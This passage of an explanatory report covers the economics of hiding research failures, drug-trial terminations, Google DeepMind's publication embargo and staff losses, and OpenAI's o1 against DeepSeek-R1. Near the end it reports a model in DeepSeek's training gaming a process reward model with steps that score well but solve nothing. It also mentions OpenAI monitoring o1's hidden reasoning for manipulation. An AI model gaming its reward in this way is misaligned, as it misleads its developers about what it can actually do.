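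Hiding a dead end is worth about 19 cents to the firm when the net prize is $1, or about $4.5 million with the more realistic figure of $24 million for the safe drug. Publishing would have to bring the firm at least that much to be worthwhile. The model leaves out the benefits of publishing, along with the cost of writing up a failure. The selfish benefits of openness that Bostrom describes, such as attracting better researchers, might be worth $4.5 million to a large company, but they come mostly from publishing successes.

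Repeated dead ends cause nearly all of the loss. When the safe drug's net value is $10 million, early switching accounts for just $44,000 of a total loss of $22 million. These figures cover only the firms' profits. Patients also lose when a firm gives up on a good drug, and Akcigit and Liu expect early switching to matter much more once patients' interests are included.

Akcigit and Liu set the model's discovery rates and costs so that the version with secrecy would roughly match real drug development, which took 10 to 15 years and cost about $480 million per drug. The results of 14.9 years and $499 million are therefore not independent evidence that secrecy slows research. The match is also loose, because the industry's figure is the time to develop one drug, while the model's figure adds up the work of two firms over several attempts. All these numbers come from the 2013 working paper.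 The journal version, Akcigit and Liu (2016), describes the same motive for silence and the same two kinds of loss.

### Paying for dead ends

If silence is worth $4.5 million to the weaker firm and costs its rival $47 million, the rival should be willing to buy the information. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why such sales are difficult, a problem known as Arrow's information paradox. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they see it, and once they've seen it they no longer have a reason to pay.

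In *Rewarding Failure*, Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki argue that failures are even harder to sell than inventions. A biotech company with a promising compound can show a buyer its early test results while keeping the chemical structure secret, and the buyer keeps negotiating because it wants the right to sell the drug. Nobody wants the right to sell a drug that doesn't work, so the seller of a failure can't reveal it in stages like this. In the laundry example, if Lab A offered to sell Lab B a finding about training on videos, Lab B would probably guess what the finding was.

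Sellers would also struggle to prove that someone had used their information without paying. Unlike a stolen invention, which eventually has to appear in a product, stolen information about a dead end only leads a company not to try something. A court would need unusually good evidence, such as an internal memo, to establish why the company hadn't tried it.

The same difficulty arises when staff change jobs. A researcher who knows that treatment X failed at one company can argue for treatment Y at the next without mentioning X. American trade-secret law covers failed research, but firms can seldom enforce it here. Guerra and colleagues mention one possible exception. Waymo, the self-driving car company, alleged that its engineer Anthony Levandowski downloaded large amounts of confidential information before leaving to found a company that Uber soon bought. Guerra and colleagues think failed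 research probably made up a significant part of that information. The case ended in 2018 with a settlement of about $245 million.

Patent law gives firms another reason to hide failures, at least early in a race. Inventors can patent only what was not obvious, and American courts treat other people's failed attempts as a sign that an invention meets that test. A firm that publishes its failures may therefore help a rival get a patent. But if published failures have ruled out all but a few options, they can instead make a patent harder to get, because the remaining options may be too obvious.

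Akcigit and Liu propose using a neutral mediator to get around Arrow's paradox. Each firm deposits money with the mediator. The first firm to find a dead end reports it, with data to prove it, and is paid from the other firm's deposit. The payment must be large enough that the firm does better by reporting at once than by waiting or leaving the scheme.

When the safe drug's net value is $10 million, the lowest payment that works is $4.7 million if the weaker firm reports, or $1.8 million if the stronger one does. The weaker firm needs more because its report brings a stronger competitor onto the safe line. These payments would prevent the $22 million loss. When the net value is $1, payments of about 50 cents and 20 cents are enough. Akcigit and Liu do not suggest adopting the scheme as it stands, because the right payments depend on the details of the model.

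The reports would also be hard to verify. Guerra and colleagues point out that an outsider may be unable to tell a real dead end from a project that a firm abandoned or barely tried. A payment of $4.7 million would cover nearly three months of the weaker firm's research spending, so the firm would profit if it could pass off one month's work as a dead end. Reports from AI labs would be at least as hard to verify.

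Courts, lawmakers and industry researchers often assume that drug patents should compensate companies for their failures as well as their successes. Feldman's *Incentivizing Failure* makes the broader objection that this encourages companies to fail more. The objection seems weaker against a small payment for information that others can use. In Akcigit and Liu's example, finding out whether a project is a dead end costs a firm $63 million on average, so a firm would not take on a hopeless project to collect $4.7 million, though it might fake one.

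Guerra and colleagues compare several legal remedies in a model where firms enter a race one after another and only one approach can succeed. If there are ten approaches, the first published failure raises the next firm's chance of choosing correctly from 10% to 11%. When only two are left, another failure raises that chance from 50% to 100%. In the model, firms invest too little in research if they earn nothing from the information their failures provide. They invest even less if the law keeps all failures secret, because later firms then have worse odds.

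A subsidy for each published failure gives the best results in the model, provided the government or the industry can work out what the failure is worth to others. Guerra and colleagues also consider "negative patents", which would let a firm sell exclusive rights to a failed result. These do less well because firms that enter later have to pay for the information, and when several firms work at the same time, those that don't buy it can still repeat the failure.

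Governments are unlikely to know what a dead end is worth, so Guerra and colleagues also outline a market run by brokers. A firm would advertise a failed project by listing its goal, cost and length. A broker would compare the details with a buyer's plans in confidence and estimate their value, and the buyer would see the details only after agreeing to pay. Guerra and colleagues found little evidence that firms trade failures now. They conclude that the best policy is probably a mixture of trade-secret protection and prizes that eventually makes the information free for everyone to use. They suggest that the government might buy the secrets and publish them, but they leave open how it would set the price.

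### How rivals react when a drug fails

In Akcigit and Liu's model, a firm that learns a line of research is a dead end drops it at once. Real companies may doubt the news or think their own version is better. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, examined how companies reacted to such news, using records of more than 10,600 drug projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. A project is one drug for one disease. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients, and only about 16% of projects that reach it end in an approved drug.

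Krieger sorted competing projects by market, meaning the disease, and by technology, meaning what the drug acts on in the body's chemistry and how. He compared the rate at which rivals ended their own projects in the two quarters after a company announced that it had stopped a phase II or phase III project with the rate for projects of the same age, for the same disease, without such recent news. He counted a failure only if no drug with the same technology had yet been approved for that disease.

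| Rival's failed project | Change in the rate at which firms ended their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same technology, any market | Up 23% |
| Same technology, same market | Up 109% |
| Same technology, different market | Up 17% |
| Different technology, same market | No significant change |

The 23% figure is Krieger's own, although the coefficient he reports implies about 32%. Either way, firms reacted to failures of drugs like their own, most strongly when the failed drug was for the same disease.

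A firm also has a reason to continue when a competitor drops out, because it can win more of the market. Krieger found no such effect on average when the failed drug used a different technology. But where few companies were developing drugs for a disease, one company's exit made the others significantly more likely to continue.

Krieger has good evidence that shared problems, which could make similar drugs fail at about the same time without any firm learning from another, are not the main explanation. Firms did not end more projects in the months just before a rival's announcement, and the results were much the same for projects too young to have completed their own trials.

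Companies occasionally say that they are reacting to a rival. In 2018, after the period Krieger studied, the drug company Incyte announced the failure of a cancer drug that blocks the enzyme IDO. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and gave the failure of Incyte's drug as the reason. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained when it bought a company for $1.25 billion.

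Most firms carried on, however. In an average quarter, firms ended 1.2% of their phase II projects. If that rate doubles to about 2.5% after the closest kind of rival fails, 95% of projects are still running six months later, though some of these are no longer active. When Krieger also counted projects with no further reported work as ended, the average rate was 4% a quarter and firms reacted similarly to rivals' failures, which would leave about 84% running after six months. The laundry example's assumption that Lab B had an even chance of stopping after it read Lab A's post now looks optimistic.

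The drug companies may have been right to continue. Two drugs with the same target can behave very differently, so a rival's failure seldom proves that the target is a dead end. This also suggests that Akcigit and Liu's model overstates how much firms would save by sharing, because in the model one firm's dead end is always a dead end for the other.

Companies reacted less to rivals once they had results of their own. For projects in phase III, the larger trials that follow phase II, they showed no reaction when a rival failed in phase II. A warning therefore seems most useful to a lab that has just started a project.

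Krieger estimates that if firms had not learned from one another's failures, they would have ended 129 fewer projects during phase II and spent 1,683 more project-quarters on trials, an increase of 3.7%. He concludes that this learning redirected more than $2 billion of research spending. That is a little over $110 million a year for the whole industry over the 18 years of the study.

This rough estimate assumes that firms would have started the same projects if failures had been secret. It also can't show whether they were right to stop. After a similar drug failed, some may have abandoned one that would have worked.

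Firms also seemed more willing to start risky projects when many others were testing the same technology, perhaps because they expected to learn from the others' results. Krieger warns that this may make sense for each company but leave the industry's research with too little variety. Public failures can save firms money on individual projects while also encouraging them to crowd into the same areas.

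The study measures what rivals learned from disclosed failures, but not any harm to the companies that disclosed them. Announcing a failure might have made it harder for a company to raise money, or helped a competitor overtake it. Eli Lilly's share price fell by 10.5% in a day when it reported the failure of an Alzheimer's drug in 2016, but investors were presumably reacting to the failure itself, which the company could not have hidden for long.

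Drug companies have little choice about disclosing such news. They have to register their trials in public databases, and they usually announce discontinued projects in press releases, investor documents or financial filings. They have more choice about the details, which may appear years later or never. The study therefore offers little evidence about a lab that volunteers a failure while its rivals keep theirs secret.

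### Conditions in AI and robotics

Most AI and robotics labs have something like the safe line to protect, because a lab that gives up on one way of training robots usually moves to another, and its rivals could do the same. According to the robotics newsletter, labs that are far from a market gain little from secrecy. But in Akcigit and Liu's model, a firm hides a dead end to avoid more competition on its next project, and this could happen well before anyone sells a robot. Lab A might keep quiet about a dead end to get a head start with its pressure-sensing gloves. If it has no next project, perhaps because it is about to close, it doesn't have this reason for secrecy.

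AI labs probably gain less from hiding dead ends than the drug firms in the model, where only the first firm to finish a drug earns anything from it. Several companies can sell similar chatbots at the same time, so a lab that faces another competitor on its next project may lose some sales but not all of them.

AI labs can also keep their successes secret, at least for a while, whereas the firms in the model have to patent theirs. A lab that hears nothing about an approach can't tell whether its rivals have given up on it or are using it in their best products. The belief formula would not work here, because silence could mean that a rival has succeeded. Labs might then spend even longer on a dead end, thinking a rival may have made it work.

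A drug's failure is also much clearer. Phase II trials usually compare the drug with a placebo or the existing treatment in randomly assigned groups of patients. AI experiments seldom produce such clear results, and an idea that fails may work on a larger model. DeepSeek published some of its failed approaches, but a rival with more computing power could reasonably have tried them again. If most drug companies continued after a similar drug failed in a well-run trial, AI labs may well react even less to a short description of a failed experiment.

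Robot failures are also harder to interpret because robots combine many technologies. A robot that drops a shirt may have a poor hand, a poor camera or a poorly trained model. Krieger says it is unclear how much makers of self-driving cars can learn from one another's failures.

In one respect, though, AI and robotics labs resemble the drug companies that reacted most to rivals' failures. Many labs train similar models on similar kinds of data and hope to sell to the same customers, so one lab's failure is often relevant to both the technology and the market of another. But labs don't have to register a training run in advance or announce that it failed, and without such records nobody can repeat Krieger's study on them.

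Drug trials also take much longer than small AI experiments. Half of phase II trials last more than two years, so a company has a strong reason to take a rival's results seriously. A lab can repeat a small AI experiment in days instead of relying on a rival's report. A published failure is more useful when repeating the work would require a very large training run or a year of collecting robot data.

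## Google DeepMind: tighter publication rules and the loss of researchers

Nobody has ever required Google to publish its AI research, but for years it published a great deal. It tightened its publication rules in 2023, and again by April 2025, so that competitors would learn less from its work. Over roughly the same period, Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, went from hiring about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left to hiring about two.

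### The transformer paper

The transformer, a design for neural networks, is probably the most valuable idea that Google gave away. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented it as a better way to translate text. Most translation systems then used recurrent networks, which work through a sentence word by word. Each step depends on the one before, so extra chips do little to speed up the process. During training, a transformer handles all the words of a sentence at once, so engineers can divide the work among many chips and use far more text.

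A transformer relates words to one another through a calculation called attention. For each word it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with every word's key to score how relevant each word is, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the words, *d* is the length of each key, and softmax converts scores into weights. Long keys tend to produce large scores, which can stall training, so the formula divides them by √d.

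The paper also gave the number of layers, the training settings, the public datasets and the hardware, so a competent engineer could rebuild the system. Rivals had good reason to try, because the larger model beat the best earlier English-to-French system with about a fiftieth of the computation, after 3.5 days on a single machine with eight chips. The paper even mentions that an alternative, learned way of marking word order made no difference. But a note on who did what credits one author, Niki Parmar, with testing "countless" variants, and a paper has room for only a few.

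OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, the "T" in ChatGPT. Chip makers also benefited. At a 2024 event with the paper's authors, Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, traced everything the industry was enjoying back to the transformer's introduction.

It is less clear how much Google lost by publishing. Attention was already common in translation systems, usually alongside a recurrent network, and Vaswani and colleagues cite three other designs meant to reduce word-by-word computation, so secrecy would probably have delayed rivals rather than stopped them. Google was also slow to turn its invention into a chatbot. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, executives feared public demonstrations could damage the company's reputation and its search-advertising business. OpenAI needed the published method to build ChatGPT, but it also benefited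 from Google's reluctance to release something similar first.

Google also gained from the paper. It was using transformers in its search engine by 2019 and could read whatever other labs published about improving them. Openness also helped with hiring. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, recalls that for a decade technology companies attracted academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. These benefits are hard to value, so it is unclear whether they were worth more than a head start on OpenAI.

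### Where the eight authors went

All eight of the paper's authors eventually left Google. *Part V · The Transformer*, an anonymous online history, lists where most of them went, and Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) covers the latest moves.

| Author | After leaving Google |
|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | Left first and built NEAR Protocol, a blockchain platform |
| Aidan Gomez | Co-founded Cohere, a language-model company |
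| Jakob Uszkoreit | Co-founded Inceptive, which designs RNA with neural networks |
| Noam Shazeer | Co-founded Character.AI, returned to Google in 2024, and left for OpenAI in June 2026 |
| Ashish Vaswani | Co-founded Adept and then Essential AI, whose team Nvidia hired in June 2026 |
| Niki Parmar | Co-founded Adept and Essential AI with Vaswani |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Joined OpenAI |
| Llion Jones | Left last and co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo |

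At least six of them had left by the end of 2021, when Google still published freely, so permission to publish was not enough to keep them. Advisor Perspectives (2023) blames the company's size. Google had about 7,100 people working on AI in 2023, compared with roughly 150 AI researchers at OpenAI, and Google's scientists needed several layers of managers to approve their ideas. Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026), a Chinese profile of Shazeer, similarly says he first left because he had pushed Google to launch a chatbot called Meena and couldn't get approval.

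Publishing may even have made the authors harder to keep, because it showed investors and rivals who they were. Jones remarked that few people know his name, but that he can explain in five seconds that he was on the team behind the "T" in ChatGPT. Reputation, one of Bostrom's selfish reasons for openness, makes researchers want to publish, but it belongs to them rather than to their employer.

In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that brought Shazeer back to help lead work on Gemini, its family of AI models. He stayed for about two years. Axios points out that the most sought-after researchers offer more than the knowledge in their papers. They can judge which ideas are worth pursuing, they have run enormous experiments, and other scientists follow them. They presumably also remember what didn't work. If strict publication rules push such people out, a rival could learn more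 by hiring one of them than it would have from the papers.

### Products first, then an embargo

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT launched, Google's longtime head of AI, Jeff Dean, told the research division that it would now share papers only after turning the work into products. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a Washington Post article from that May, bases this account on two people who knew what Dean had said at the meeting. Dean's researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, and he said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading them. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* notes that OpenAI was also becoming more secretive.

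Many staff at the meeting liked the new policy and posted cheerful emoji, hoping it would help Google regain its lead. Others worried that a competitor would publish their discoveries first, or that managers would use the extra approvals to bury awkward papers. Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher Google had laid off in January, compared the change to a move from peacetime, when a company gains by helping the whole field grow, to wartime, when it also has to consider how fast its competitors' share is growing. The robotics newsletter expects Physical Intelligence to become more secretive as it gets closer to a product, for much the same reason.

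Google merged Dean's group, Google Brain, into DeepMind that spring. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers also found it harder to publish work that revealed valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in Google's products.

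DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. The reply doesn't contradict the report of an embargo.

Epoch AI estimated that open models trail closed ones by only about three months on average. If that is right, many rivals will have found the idea or a substitute for it during a six-month delay, before the paper appears. DeepMind's researchers still get a publication, unless another lab has published first, but competitors benefit much less from it.

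DeepMind's reluctance to publish unflattering results deprives customers and labs with similar models of warnings about weaknesses in Gemini. A paper on such a weakness does little to help a competitor build a better model, though it might help the competitor's sales. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. That can't have been to protect a technical lead. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid provoking OpenAI into publishing weaknesses in DeepMind's models.

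Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would release something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. More than two million researchers have used AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and it won DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a Nobel Prize, so it is the best example of how openness has raised the lab's standing. Abildgaard's company makes AI tools for scientists and has an interest in such releases. The reported embargo covers generative AI, where Google faces the most competition, and might not apply to a similar project in biology.

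There is no public sign that Google has relaxed the embargo since. It still discloses some failures, such as an accident during a model's training, which it described in October 2026. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a dispute in November 2026 in which DeepMind employees in London protested against a contract clause that forbids them to disparage the company. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that it doesn't hold people to the clause after they leave, and that recent recruits have signed different contracts.

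### What the hiring figures measure

The best numbers on DeepMind's staff come from Zeki Data, a British company that shared its analysis with Nolan. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, leaving out managers, interns and people in non-technical or customer-facing jobs. It used only public information, compiled in August 2026, so it may have missed some researchers.

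DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 it made 49% of the hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Zeki found no sharper regional drop at any major AI lab. Other labs' ratios are for 2025:

| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff |
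|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

The ratio of hires to departures can fall because a lab is hiring less, even if no more people are leaving. A lab of 1,000 people that loses 50 a year has a ratio of 12 to 1 if it hires 600 and 2 to 1 if it hires 100. Fast-growing labs also score well because many of their staff have only just arrived. DeepMind is much older than Anthropic, so it was bound to compare badly.

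The first ratio may also be too high. Google merged Brain into DeepMind in the second quarter of 2023, and Zeki may have counted the transferred staff as new arrivals.

DeepMind's share of hiring in the region could have fallen just because its competitors opened offices and hired more people. According to Zeki, research and engineering hiring across the sector grew by 23% a year. If hiring in the region grew that fast for three years, the number of people DeepMind hired there would have fallen by about 30%, while its share fell by more than 60%.

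Zeki also reports a "net loss" of specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound. They made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. But if two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. It probably had more of them than before, though they may have become a smaller share of its staff.

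Even so, DeepMind has lost some of its most prominent people. Jumper left for Anthropic in June 2026, the same week Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI. Dean left in August with three well-known colleagues to found a start-up, Discovery Loop, and Hassabis stepped down as chief executive the same day to become chairman.

### Whether the rules drove people away

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, points out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. But the published ratios cover only the start and end of a period of more than three years. Quarterly figures might show whether the ratio fell suddenly when DeepMind introduced the embargo or had been falling steadily since 2023. The first ratio also dates from after Dean's announcement, so there is no measurement from before the rules began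 to tighten.

There is some direct evidence that the rules mattered. The Washington Post article reports that a group of researchers left Google in early 2023 because of the restrictions on publishing, but doesn't say how many. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack AI systems so that others can defend them, moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in March 2025, a month before the Financial Times report. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) calls Google Brain in 2018 by far the best place to do research in the open and writes that a lot had changed since. Willison, in *Career Update*, attributes the move partly to friction over publishing after the merger.

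Carlini also argued that no organisation can make AI safe on its own, so researchers have to talk about what they are doing. Security researchers look for flaws, and DeepMind's rules seem to have made that kind of work harder to publish. Carlini's experience is therefore good evidence about security researchers, but someone who makes Gemini run faster may have minded the rules much less.

The five current and former employees who discussed the departures with Nolan gave other reasons, including large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration at being behind, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and were suddenly asked to build products. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan,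 2026) also cites 60-hour weeks and repeated delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over a deal that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. A Google spokesperson said that people regularly move between technology companies.

The turn to products is particularly hard to separate from the publication rules as a reason for leaving. Google adopted both in response to ChatGPT, and a researcher who wanted to do open-ended science and publish it would have disliked both. If Google had restored the old publication policy in 2025 but kept everyone working on Gemini, many of these researchers would probably still have left.

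One test of the rules' effect is to compare the fields they covered with those they didn't. If the embargo drove people away, DeepMind should have done worst in generative AI. Zeki's figures partly fit this, since the lab's balance was worse in language models than in robotics and machine learning for science. But rivals also pay the most for language-model specialists. And 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left, although protein research was not an obvious target of the embargo. DeepMind had moved most of the 29 to other projects in the year before July 2026, which seems a likelier reason for the recent departures among them.

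### Anthropic and Meta

The departing researchers' destinations also don't fit the theory well. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. A researcher who mainly wanted to publish new methods for language models would have had little reason to choose OpenAI.

According to Albergotti, in early 2024 Anthropic was committed to publishing all its safety research but withheld findings about what makes its models more powerful, for competitive reasons. Bostrom similarly distinguishes safety methods from other findings. Anthropic scored very low in the 2025 transparency index for what goes into its models, which suggests that it was still guarding its methods almost two years later.

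Anthropic could therefore offer Carlini more freedom to publish than DeepMind did, while offering a specialist in training methods no more and perhaps less. Yet Anthropic had the highest ratio of arrivals to departures of the four labs, so it can recruit well without publishing its most valuable methods. Its rapid growth and the prospect of a stock-market listing, however, make it a poor example for an ordinary company.

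Meta is a useful comparison because it was unusually open for a large company. In early 2024 Albergotti called it the only exception to the growing secrecy, since it published its research and let almost anyone download its Llama models. This openness did not protect it from losing staff. Its ratio in 2025 was only 3 to 1, well below those of two more secretive labs.

But Meta was also becoming more secretive by then. Its transparency score roughly halved in 2025, partly because the index changed, and it has since moved towards closed models. Some of the people who left Meta in 2025 may have been reacting to this secrecy, while others may have left over pay or the company's direction, as at Google. The following year, Meta was the second most common destination for people leaving DeepMind, and its large cash offers are a more obvious reason for that than its publication policy.

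### Ideas that never become products

University researchers probably lose more from these rules than Google's rivals do, because academics can't hire someone from DeepMind to learn what the papers leave out. Josh Albrecht, the technology chief of the AI start-up Imbue, told Albergotti that secrecy had hampered academic work. He added that most of the largest and most successful AI companies were building on research from Google or universities. Daniel Zhang of Stanford noted that companies still published many papers but were less likely to explain how their most advanced models worked.

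Albergotti gives an older example of outsiders developing an idea that a company had set aside. In 1975 IBM conceived a simpler kind of computer processor, known as RISC, but didn't pursue it because the company had no business use for it. Researchers at Berkeley learned of the idea five years later and spent years developing it with government money. Nearly every smartphone now uses a RISC processor.

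A six-month embargo would hardly have affected that history. Dean's 2023 rule could have prevented it, because under a strict reading Google would never publish research that doesn't lead to a product, including promising ideas it has no use for and all of its failed attempts.

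## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1: a hidden method and a published one

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and kept its training method secret. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming, and published its method along with two approaches that had failed. Because the two labs worked on the same problem at nearly the same time, the case gives an unusually direct view of how long secrecy protects a method and what others do with a published one.

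### From a promise to publish to GPT-4

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. In its founding announcement, quoted in Fortune (2015), it strongly encouraged researchers to publish their papers, blog posts or code and promised to share any patents. Later, when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI still described itself as a non-profit that published at leading conferences and gave away software tools.

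By March 2023 OpenAI had changed its mind. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the model's scores on dozens of exams, but not its size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. It did disclose that it had accurately predicted one measure of GPT-4's final performance from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Rivals learned that such predictions were possible, which helps in planning an expensive run, but not how to build a system that predictable.

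Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was mainly about competition. He also told The Verge that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research, because AI would eventually be too powerful to give away (quoted in Boucher, *Incoming hot take on this Verge article*). In an April 2023 talk, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (Stanford eCorner), he acknowledged that open models keep power from concentrating in the companies that build AI. He thought it would be irresponsible to release very powerful models in future, but said that current ones were not that capable. If so, competition explains OpenAI's decision to hide GPT-4's size and hardware in 2023 better than safety does.

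### What OpenAI revealed about o1

Before it answers, o1 writes a long chain of thought, in which it tries ideas and corrects mistakes. OpenAI explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that the model had learned to do this through reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error training that rewards a model for good results. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12%.

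OpenAI did not explain what it rewarded, which problems it used or how much computation the training took. It also hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary. Its reasons included user experience and competitive advantage. It also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, and thought this would work only if it did not train the model to make its reasoning presentable. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison called it frustrating that customers had to pay for tokens they couldn't see.

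Even so, rivals learned from the announcement that reinforcement learning could greatly improve a model's reasoning, and that o1 kept improving with more training and more time to think. Such clues can also mislead. Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* presents o1 as combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo also searched through possible moves, so outsiders could easily have assumed that o1 used search too. DeepSeek tried a similar search and named AlphaGo as its inspiration, although nothing indicates that it got the idea from OpenAI.

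### DeepSeek's method

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. Both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model that had learned to predict text but had no further training as an assistant. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone:

1. The model receives a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a sum or a programming task with test cases.
2. It writes 16 solutions, each with its own chain of thought.
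3. A simple program gives a solution one point if the final answer is right and none if it is wrong. A smaller check rewards the model for marking where its reasoning begins and ends.
4. The training software compares each solution's reward with the average for the group.
5. It then adjusts the model to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at once.

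The comparison in the fourth step produces a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Ignoring the reward for format, if 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage rises to 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect on the model.

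If all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a base model that already guesses right some of the time, as Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. A lab without such a model could not have made much use of DeepSeek's paper.

DeepSeek never showed R1-Zero how to reason. According to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, published that September, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps of 32 problems each. The model began to check its own work, and its solutions grew longer, but they also mixed English with Chinese and were hard to read.

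To fix this, DeepSeek started again from the base model to make R1. It trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model generated about 600,000 correct solutions, to which DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing. DeepSeek then retrained the base model on the combined set and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

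The January paper compares R1 with the December 2024 version of o1:

| Test | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek compared R1 with o1 using results from OpenAI's reports, because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests but was behind in science and well behind in factual knowledge. Newer models have long since overtaken both.

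### How long the secret lasted

R1 came out just over four months after OpenAI announced o1. In the same month, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a report on its model Kimi k1.5. Pandaily's article *Kimi k1.5* called the model the first from outside OpenAI to match the full version of o1. Neither company had time to build on the other's paper, so at least two labs caught up without a published method. By this measure, secrecy protected OpenAI's result for about four months, close to Epoch AI's three-month average for open models.

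The true figure could be longer or shorter than four months. OpenAI must have had the method for some time before it announced o1, so its full head start was longer. But R1 matched a version of o1 that was only about a month old. DeepSeek also had a head start, since it had already published the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1. The final training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took about 278 hours in total, or less than 12 days, so most of the four months must have gone into other work, such as finishing the base model and trying ideas.

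The four months also measure only how long rivals needed to get a similar result. OpenAI did not publish its method with o1, so the comparison can't show whether DeepSeek found the same method or a different one that works as well. DeepSeek's method took little compute once a lab had a good base model. If it had needed a training run many times larger, knowing the method would not have been enough, and OpenAI's lead would probably have lasted longer.

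### Two unsuccessful attempts

A passage of fewer than 500 words near the end of the January paper describes two approaches that DeepSeek tried early in the project and dropped.

One was a process reward model, a second AI model that scores each step of a solution. R1's training rewards only the final answer, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets full marks. Scoring each step should encourage sound reasoning as well as correct answers.

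DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution, but found it hard to define a step outside neatly structured problems and hard to tell whether a step was right. AI judgments could be unreliable, and people were too slow to check so many solutions. The model in training also learned to exploit the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. For instance, it might write steps that score well but do nothing to solve the problem. DeepSeek would have had to keep retraining the reward model, and it decided that the benefits did not justify the extra computation. It still found process reward models good at picking the best of several finished answers.

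The other approach was Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used. The program treats possible moves as the branches of a tree and spends most of its time on the promising ones. A value model estimates how likely each position is to lead to a win. The search results are then used to train both the value model and the part that proposes moves, which improves the next search. DeepSeek had its language model divide solutions into marked steps, searched through possible steps in the same way, and trained both the language model and a value model on the answers it found.

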